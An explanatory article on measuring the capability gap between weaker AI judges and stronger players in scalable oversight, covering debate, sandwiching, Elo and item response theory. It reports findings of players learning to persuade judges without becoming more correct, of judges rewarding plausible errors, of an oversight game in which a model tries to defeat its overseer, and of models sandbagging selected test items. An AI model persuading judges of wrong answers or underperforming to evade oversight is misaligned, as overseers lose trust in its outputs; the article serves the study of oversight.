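# Measuring the capability gap between a model referee and its players

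## What is a model referee, and what does it mean for it to be weaker than its players?

A model referee is a language model that decides who has won a contest between other language models. "Judge" is the more general term for a model or person that decides whether an output is right or which side has won. The models whose outputs or moves the judge assesses are its players. Developers use model judges to grade benchmarks, decide debates between models and supply the reward during training. The judge is often weaker than its players, because a laboratory training a new model may have only older or smaller models to judge it with. The capability gap is the difference in ability between player and judge on a stated scale, and it is positive when the player is stronger.

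Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had defined it as making limited human supervision sufficient to align a model in training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both definitions, reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so nearly everything known about such protocols comes from experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists the main proposals. Some build a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones, or train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Others use a judge, who in debate hears two models argue for opposing answers and in consultancy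 questions a single model that argues for one answer.

### Self-play with a model as judge

In self-play, a model improves by playing against itself. The method produced superhuman programs for Go and poker, where the rules settle every game and a program can play as many games as its hardware allows. Language models have no such rules. *SPADE* (2026) reviews several substitutes that researchers have tried. SPIN trains a model to distinguish its own outputs from human-written ones, Self-Rewarding Language Models has the model grade its own answers, and R-Zero makes two copies of a model, one to set problems and one to solve them.

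*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that most self-play systems that work without human-written data still need answers that a program can check by matching a string, comparing a number or running code. A travel itinerary can't be checked this way, because many itineraries are acceptable and whether one is better than another depends on budget, timing and taste. A person or a model has to compare them, and people are too slow for training runs that produce many thousands of outputs.

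In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this kind of task. They found that when a judge scores each plan separately, the scores bunch together as the player improves (between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, for example). Repeated scores of the same plan then vary about as much as scores of different plans. So they had the judge compare two plans at a time, in both orders, and advanced the winner in a knockout tournament. The resulting model beat reference plans 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a model trained on scores. Two proprietary models judged these comparisons, so the evidence of improvement depends on the same kind of verdict as the training did.

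A training loop from Google DeepMind shows the parts more clearly because it uses mathematics, where an answer key exists. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) kept the key out of debate training and used it only to measure the results. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward.) One model plays both "Alice", who writes a solution to a competition-style problem, and "Bob", who reads that solution and writes a critique of at most 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, solution and critique, then votes eight times independently on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The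 training algorithm updates the shared model from both roles, while the judge stays frozen.

That judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The player started slightly below this level, overtook it after a little training and peaked at about 74.7%. A version without Bob peaked at 72.6% and then got worse, and training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore gained only about two points over the version without Bob, or about 45% of the gap between that version and training on the answer key. The judge's verdicts were still good enough to train on, even though it was eight points worse at the task than the player at its peak.

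### Solving, recognising and persuading

Theorists sometimes reduce the comparison to one number. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives every model a capability κ and assumes that accuracy rises with κ. Its stronger assumption sets the judge's κ below that of both models advising it. A single number simplifies proofs, but it combines three abilities that experiments can measure separately: solving a task, recognising a correct solution, and persuading a judge.

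Recognising a correct solution can be much easier than finding one, as factoring shows. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors of the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1, which are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them reportedly took him years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in an afternoon, and can reject a false pair with equal certainty. A judge who could not find the factors can therefore still check another person's answer.

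The case is simple because the solution comes with a short check, which many tasks lack. Judging can be hard even for the mathematics in the DeepMind loop, because the judge has to rule on Alice's final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. As Kenton and colleagues note, a judge that spots the fault may have to work out the answer itself. It would then be solving the problem rather than only recognising a correct solution.

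For language models, the evidence is mixed. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems from three then-frontier models and had mathematicians mark each of the 1,860 steps. Each model then graded its own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is meaningful because the two shares would have been equal for a model that approved every step. It also gives some reason to hope that a verifier can be weaker than the model it checks.

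However, when Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on the same benchmark, the weak ones approved nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 54.3% across correct and incorrect steps, where random guessing would give 50%. Its two published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. A judge like this looks competent as long as its players are mostly right. Verifiers that were better at solving hard problems also tended to rank higher, which suggests that a model needs some minimum ability to solve problems in order to recognise correct work.

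Other work fits this picture of a loose connection:

- In clinical reasoning, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025) found verifiers often above 70% accuracy on material where solvers were below 50%. On one of its families of problems, though, verifier accuracy was only 20% to 60%.
- *S2J* (2025) found that solving ability limits judging ability, and also that models often misjudge problems they can solve. It measures the second failure as P(j = 0 | s = 1), the probability of a wrong judgement given a correct solution.
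- For factual recall, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust advantage for verification only within a particular range of exposure to the facts in training, and cites other tasks on which generation runs ahead of verification.

So a judge's score as a solver is a poor substitute for testing it as a judge. Judging may also involve more than one skill. In Kwan and colleagues' system, the judge writes a list of criteria for each task and then grades answers against it. Changing the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the player's average benchmark score by only 0.7 points, while cutting the model that writes the criteria from 8 to 4 billion lowered it by 2.8. A small model may be good enough for grading if a larger one has written the criteria.

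Persuading is the ability to move the judge's verdict, in either direction. Kenton and colleagues separated it from recognising by training Bob in two further ways, this time with the answer key. When they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, Bob learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded Bob for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict, progress was slow. They suspect that the judge's verdict was hard to change or that the feedback was noisy. Being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one did not carry over into getting the judge to agree.

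A player can also become more persuasive without getting better at solving problems. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics using the model's own verdicts as the reward, so player and judge began as equally good solvers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the model could reason step by step, the excess of acceptances over correct answers shrank to about 0.09, so the main result comes from an especially vulnerable setup. Even so, comparing the two as solvers at the start would have shown no gap and so would not have revealed the risk.

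How much persuasion matters depends on the judge and the format of the contest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and a much smaller Qwen model as judges of claims about Covid and climate. Both became more accurate when a consultant persuaded them of the right answer and much less accurate when it persuaded them of the wrong one. Debate reduced that loss of accuracy. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one group of Gemma judges was 77.0% accurate before hearing any arguments. After a debate, their accuracy rose to 94.8% when the argument for the correct statement came first and fell to 29.3% when it came second. Speaking order decided many of those debates, so a debater's win rate can reflect something other than skill at arguing.

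### Elo ratings

To put a number on any of these abilities, researchers usually borrow from chess. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often each player will win:

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_self)/400))

Here p is a player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are chess conventions that only set the size of a rating point.

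| Lead in rating points | Expected win rate | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Conversely, a player that wins a share p of its games leads by 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points, so a 75% win rate means a lead of about 191 points. If a player wins every game, its lead is too large to measure from that number of games, and the formula gives no finite value.

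Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool changes no prediction, and a rating of 1,300 is uninformative without the other players' ratings. For the same reason, ratings from separate pools cannot be compared. Using ratings also means assuming that strength lies on a single scale. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A must lead C by 400 and win 91% of their games. When real results do not fit this pattern, the ratings are a compromise between them.

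An Elo rating measures whatever decided the games behind it. If a judge decided them, the rating includes skill at persuading that judge. In Zhou's result, acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94, though the player had become no better at mathematics. If each accepted answer counts as a win over the judge, that rise is worth a little over 300 Elo points. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, explicitly treat oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, Houdini, that tries to defeat oversight. Every model gets a separate rating for each role.

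### What the number is for

The most immediate use of measuring the gap is choosing a judge. Larger judges cost more to run, and a training run calls its judge constantly, so a developer wants the cheapest model that can still judge the players reliably.

Measuring the gap can also show when to replace the judge. In the training loops described above, the judge is frozen while the player keeps training, so the gap tends to widen as training succeeds. In one of Kwan and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a copy of the player as it was at the start, and the player's average benchmark score rose from 37.7 to 43.1 over three rounds. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the training signal can invert once debaters become more capable than their judge, rewarding sophisticated errors that look plausible to the judge.

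The most ambitious use of the capability gap is to estimate how often oversight will fail. Engels and colleagues observe that American rules require aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year, whereas most guarantees about chains of AI overseers have been qualitative. Elo ratings can at least be converted into a probability of failure. A Guard that trails its opponent by 200 points should win 24% of the time, falling to 9% at 400 points. Those figures apply to ratings from the oversight game itself, and a 400-point gap on a general leaderboard may correspond to a much better or much worse chance of winning.

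## How do experiments create a gap between judge and player?

To test a weak judge, researchers need a task on which the player has an advantage and somebody knows the right answer. If the player outperformed every expert, the right answer would be hard to establish, so researchers usually weaken the judge instead. They hide a text from it, take away its tools or step-by-step reasoning, choose a smaller or older model, or recruit people who don't know the subject as judges. These handicaps produce different capability gaps, and a result from one may not hold for another.

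### Sandwiching

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more about a task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts check the result only at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice. Clinicians then supply the reference answer, which nobody would have for a superhuman system.

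Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They replaced the experts with existing answer keys, and the non-experts could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, so the participants lacked knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. An educated adult can answer these after 15 to 30 minutes of reading, but the participants lacked time because they were given only five minutes.

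| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores. But the model's lead over unaided people depended on how it was prompted. When the researchers just asked it the MMLU questions, it scored 57.2%, the same as unaided people. Adding five worked examples raised its score to 61.9%, and a procedure that also generated 20 chains of reasoning and kept the best raised it to 65.6%. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one of the five participants on each of the two tasks, because these people beat the model unaided, with scores of 84% and 89%. The exclusions are defensible, since a sandwiching experiment needs non-experts who do worse than the model, but they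 left only four people per task.

Non-experts can also be stronger than the model in some areas. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and concluded that the participants probably knew some things the model did not. On MMLU, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This fits a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. With this strategy, a person and a model can together outscore either one alone even if the person never catches the model's mistakes, but the advantage shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with people who lacked the relevant expertise and found no overall advantage for the simple protocols they tested, although showing people arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong.

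Researchers still use the design, often with models in the human roles. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied non-experts who want a website but lack the expertise and time to specify it. In the large-scale tests, DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert, and another model applied a checklist in place of the expert. The specification GPT-5 wrote after an ordinary conversation met 50.3% of the requirements. A guided series of multiple-choice questions raised this to 67.0%. The researchers checked their simulated user against real ones, but it was still a capable model acting as a layperson, with the full list of wishes in its instructions.

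### Hiding information

Many debate experiments weaken a model judge by hiding a text from it. The debaters read a story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote. A program marks whether each quotation appears in the story. Experimenters can control the gap precisely and remove it by giving the judge the story.

Hiding a text from the judge gives the player more information, but the player need not reason any better than the judge. Hiding the text also makes the unaided judge an easy baseline to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that a judge who answers alone has less information than one who hears a debate. A protocol may therefore look successful just because it passes on information.

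Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared hidden information with differences in ability. The models are now old, but this is still one of the broadest comparisons. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides of each debate. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. There were nine tasks, with 128 two-answer questions sampled from each:

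- In three tasks the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. One of these used graduate-level science questions and gave the debaters an expert's explanation of the answer.
- In five tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw. They covered exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and the same science questions without the explanation.
- The ninth task combined text and images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

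The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate helped three of the four judges when the article was hidden, including the judge that was the same model as the debaters. Every judge did better by reading the article than by judging a debate without it. In earlier work on QuALITY that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the checked quotations seem to have helped judges more than the arguments did. Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore come from giving the judge evidence it lacked, rather than from helping it follow reasoning it couldn't do itself.

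When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They also suspect that training had prepared these models to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates. If so, the judges' measured weakness would be partly due to unfamiliarity with the format.

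In a review of 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 misjudged, 12 were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's case, so the judge had the information it needed but could not use it. This kind of failure is easy to miss when what the judge lacks is a quotation from a hidden text. Some later work does not hide texts from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees both the coding task or puzzle and the candidate answer.

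### Withholding tools and reasoning

Another approach is to give the player a tool that the judge lacks. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let some of their debaters use a calculator on 100 school mathematics problems, but not the judge, GPT-4o-mini. This could isolate one advantage, and it resembles real situations where a player can run code and its judge can only read the output. However, it doesn't create a gap in the understanding needed to choose the right calculation.

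We can learn little about calculators from this experiment, though, because it was a small demonstration and the published scores combine debaters with and without the tool. The wrong answers were also supposed to contain conceptual errors rather than arithmetic slips, so a calculator would not have exposed most of them. The judge also needed little help, since its score without debate is equivalent to putting an average probability of about 0.81 on the right answer, and debate raised this to between 0.84 and 0.86.

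Experimenters can also let only one side reason step by step. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters wrote private reasoning before each argument, while the judge by default answered immediately. When the researchers let the judge reason as well, its accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so withholding reasoning created no measurable gap in that study. They suggest that weak judges may have followed their own reasoning and disregarded the better reasoning in the debate.

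This result may not hold for newer models, which developers train to reason at length. Suppressing a model's reasoning can be a severe handicap. In Zhou's experiment on school mathematics, described earlier, it held a small model's accuracy near 20%. But it doesn't change the judge's factual knowledge. The judge and player could even be the same model, in which case letting the judge reason would close the gap.

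### Choosing weaker models and non-expert people

A smaller or older model used as the judge knows less, reasons less well and may be easier to persuade. This combination of weaknesses is probably closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for, but the experimenter cannot tell which weakness caused a failure and has to measure the size of the gap separately.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro et al., October 2026) tested people and weaker models as judges on the same material. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and had no hidden text or answer key. The researchers wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement for each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. One pair concerned whether the Frontier supercomputer was the first public exascale machine or only the first petascale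 one. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so each judge's first choice served as a baseline.

The study collected 507 decisions from people across five experiments, and its main result for debate comes from 92 of them. Accuracy in that group rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), with 20.7% of judges switching from the false statement to the true one and 4.3% switching the other way. In a separate group of 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

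The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing because about half of its members held a false view of the general topic, such as that nobody had developed supersonic aircraft, and the false statements were consistent with that view. Members with the false view improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and the rest from 61.7% to 70.2%. With only 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, even though the improvement is statistically significant. Grouping judges in threes and weighting their votes by confidence helped, with group accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

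The eight model judges started much higher. These are the results for the six with published before-and-after scores, when the researchers had not given them any particular belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
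| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also became less accurate, but not significantly. GPT-5.2 was the only judge with a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's drop narrowly misses the usual .05 threshold, so it is suggestive at most. Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy when it questioned a consultant (84.4% to 76.6%, p = .041), so debate was not unusually bad for it. Some of Gemma's loss may reflect the strong effect of speaking order described in the previous section.

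Carro and colleagues also tried weakening the judges by instructing them to hold a true or a false view of the topic, which lowered their accuracy before the debate to around 50%. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, while the changes for the other three proprietary models were small. An instructed belief is an unusual handicap because the model may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a judge that keeps its view after the debate might be following its instructions.

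In an appendix, they defend defining the gap by general benchmarks. They argue that a hidden text or a missing tool gives the player only one advantage, whereas a future system would probably be ahead in reasoning, knowledge, creativity and persuasion together. Leaderboards at least sample several abilities. They also support the ranking by noting that the people were not experts in the topics and that the judges' answers before the debate show directly how much the judges knew. The debater never changes, so all variation in the gap comes from the judges.

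The researchers call the measure imperfect in the appendix and concede that the gap is narrow for the proprietary models, which could explain those models' mixed results. They do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would pick the true statement itself, reasoning that a debater assigned the false side needs other skills, such as arguing consistently against its own knowledge. That is a fair point about persuasion, but it leaves the gap in knowledge unmeasured. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time on its own, so no debater could have been more than about seven points more accurate on these statements.

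Carro and colleagues tentatively offer one explanation, that debate works best at intermediate gaps, which would also fit the 2024 results. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater and the small open models were too far behind. But their own data fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Sonnet 4, so it was presumably closer to the debater, yet it improved. The people presumably had the largest gap, and they improved too. However, it may be a mistake to put people and models on one scale, because they differ in more than capability.

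### Does one number describe the gap?

The July 2026 paper *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, does put every participant on a single scale, the capability κ mentioned earlier. One increasing function f turns the κ of the judge (J) and its two advisers (1 and 2) into accuracy at answering alone:

Acc_J = f(κ_J), Acc₁ = f(κ₁), Acc₂ = f(κ₂)

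In the weaker version of the theory, the judge only has to be less capable than one of the advisers. The judge's capability, κ_J, also determines how accurate it is when the advisers still disagree at the end and it picks one of their two answers. It picks the correct one with probability q(κ_J), which is 1/2 for the least capable judge (κ_J = 0) and never falls as κ_J rises.

The paper derives from these assumptions that very weak judges gain little from debate. It proposes letting the advisers change their minds, so that they usually agree before the judge decides. In tests on hard multiple-choice questions where exactly one adviser was initially right, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy under this protocol and 49.2% under debate. The judges' own skill matters less when advisers can change their minds, so the debate results are the better test of κ.

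A single number describes those results poorly. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B both scored 22.8% alone on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After hearing debates with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as debaters, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma 46.8%. If equal accuracy meant equal capability, the two judges should have scored about the same after debate. On SuperGPQA, another set of graduate-level questions, both judges scored 18.1% alone, but Gemma did slightly better after hearing the same debaters, at 46.2% to 41.7%.

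Guessing may explain part of this. GPQA questions have four options, so 22.8% is no better than chance, and two judges of different ability could both score that low. A separate measure of κ might then distinguish them. But guessing does not explain why accuracy after debate was below 50% in seven of the paper's 12 comparisons, and only 32.6% in the worst one. Unless the judges often rejected both debaters' answers, the debates led them to the wrong answer more often than a coin flip would have. The formula for q does not account for debates that mislead the judge.

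A single number gives a rough ordering of models that are far apart. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that Gemma 7B was the worst judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equal, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best, which roughly matched the models' reported capabilities. This ordering fails for models that are closer together. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were within two points of each other before the debates that Carro and colleagues staged, and more than 11 points apart afterwards.

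## Can one general rating express the gap?

Researchers like a single rating because it lets them place dozens of judges and players on one scale without testing every pair, though it orders models only roughly. They usually take the rating from a leaderboard of human votes or an index that combines many benchmarks.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that opened in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers from different models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would flatter any model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength β_i and assumes that

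P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j)))

A program finds the strengths, β, that make the recorded votes most probable. The curve is the same as Elo's but in different units, so multiplying β by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives rating points.

The same fit can correct for some biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with one model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula, so that neither bias counts towards a model's strength.

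On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its chat ranking, the Text Arena, based on 9.24 million votes. The win rates below follow from the Elo formula.

| Model | Rating | Expected win rate against Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) | 1,527 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5th) | 1,507 | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (8th) | 1,502 | 46% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,466 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 37% |
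| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 22% |

The gaps are smaller than one might expect. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model that costs about a hundredth of a cent to a cent per task, trails the leader by only 222 points and should win more than a fifth of the votes, presumably because many everyday prompts are easy enough for both models. Engels and colleagues report their main results at a general gap of 400 points, which is nearly twice as wide.

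Rating differences of a few points mean little. A model with 3,000 votes in even matches has a 95% interval of about ±12 points from sampling error alone. The average model in the Text Arena has 43,000 votes, which narrows the interval to about ±3. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, five points apart, are therefore close to a tie.

Engels and colleagues use these ratings as "general Elo", the input to a function that predicts a model's rating in a particular game. They call the ratings an imperfect but reasonable measure of overall capability. They first tried them on a counting game in which programs written by the models took turns adding to a total, and the first to reach 21 won. Models with higher Arena ratings generally wrote better programs, so the votes carry some information about ability. But some of the lower-rated models did not fit the curve well, possibly because voters rewarded something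 other than intelligence.

### What voters reward

People may prefer an answer for its length, layout or confident tone. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. The counting game suggests that this claim is too strong, since rules rather than voters decided who won. Still, the objection matters for oversight, because a style that pleases voters may also sway a judge.

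Arena can correct for anything it can count, such as the length of an answer, by adding a term to the fit. It can't correct this way for answers that are convincing but wrong, because it would need to know which answers were right.

Companies can also influence their ratings by choosing which models to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models and found that Arena had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

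Picking the highest-scoring variant can raise a rating even when the variants are equally good. Suppose each of 27 identical variants receives 1,200 votes. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high, which is the current gap between first and fifth place.

Arena disputed the paper, saying that it contained factual errors and that any company was free to submit more models. The second point addresses the complaint about fairness better than the statistical one, because picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates a rating even if every company is allowed to do it. Fresh votes after release would gradually remove the part of the score due to luck, but not the benefit of having picked the variant that Arena's voters happen to like.

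Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. They trained models on mixtures with different amounts of this data. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Against a fixed opponent, that is a gain of about 200 Elo points, nearly the whole gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B. The comparison is loose because ArenaHard scores don't come from the public vote, but familiarity with a test's prompts can evidently be mistaken for a lot of general ability.

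Arena had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. Two models that never meet can be compared only through shared opponents, so the ratings become less reliable as those opponents disappear. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Their data end in April 2025, and Arena's practices may have changed since.

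### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, replaces votes with questions that have known answers. As *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains, many of its models make the probability of success a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. A common version is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving it. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. The fit estimates all three from a table of which models solved which items. An item works much like an opponent with a fixed rating. When a = 1, one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

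Suppose that a player has θ = 2, its judge has θ = 0, and every item has a = 1:

| Item difficulty b | Player solves | Judge solves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

The capability gap is 2 in every row, or about 347 Elo points, but the difference in scores varies from 10 to 46 percentage points. Two laboratories could therefore report very different gaps for the same pair of models just because one used an easier test. IRT avoids this by estimating difficulty separately from ability. It can also compare a judge and a player that answered different items, if enough other models answered items from both sets.

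### Composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies this method to a large table of models and benchmarks. Each benchmark plays the part of an item, with its own difficulty and slope, and the fit finds the model abilities that best explain the scores in the table. These are three of the values that Epoch AI has published, with their intervals:

| Model | Index | Interval |
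|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3–156.3 |

The two Opus models are indistinguishable on this scale. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight months before Opus 4.7, and their intervals still overlap slightly.

Other indices average a chosen set of tests, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on that index and ranks first of 74 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but it ranks eighth in the Text Arena.

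An average depends on which tests its builders include, and a high average can hide weakness in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A developer who chose it to judge code because of its overall rank would be relying on its skill in other fields.

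A high rank doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Can item response theory be trusted for AI models?

Human exams may have thousands of test-takers for each item, but AI evaluations usually have many more items than models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise. It cites simulations from the same year in which this imbalance and the non-normal distribution of model abilities were both challenges for IRT. It proposes using more of the information in each answer by recording the probability that a model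 gives to the correct option, instead of only whether the model chose it.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show that estimates can become infinite when there are few models. If an item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite, and if every model solves an item, its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. They fitted the formula to eight safety benchmarks, with data from up to 192 models. To test its stability, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and checked them in the other. On the HarmBench benchmark, these items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%.

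Their data also directly test whether one number is enough. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities on the eight benchmarks and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that only looked harmful, so an average of the two scores would hide both the strength and the weakness. These benchmarks are harder to summarise in one number than general capability is, because they reward behaviours that can conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that scores on capability benchmarks, by contrast, correlate strongly with one another.

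IRT also assumes that a model behaves normally during the test. If a player holds back, its gap over the judge will look too small. A model that fails easy items while solving hard ones produces an improbable pattern. The researchers used this to look for models they had told to change their behaviour on selected items. They caught at least 80% of these cases, with a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. A model that changed its behaviour on every item would be harder to catch this way, so in that case they compared its ability with earlier estimates.

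### Saturated benchmarks

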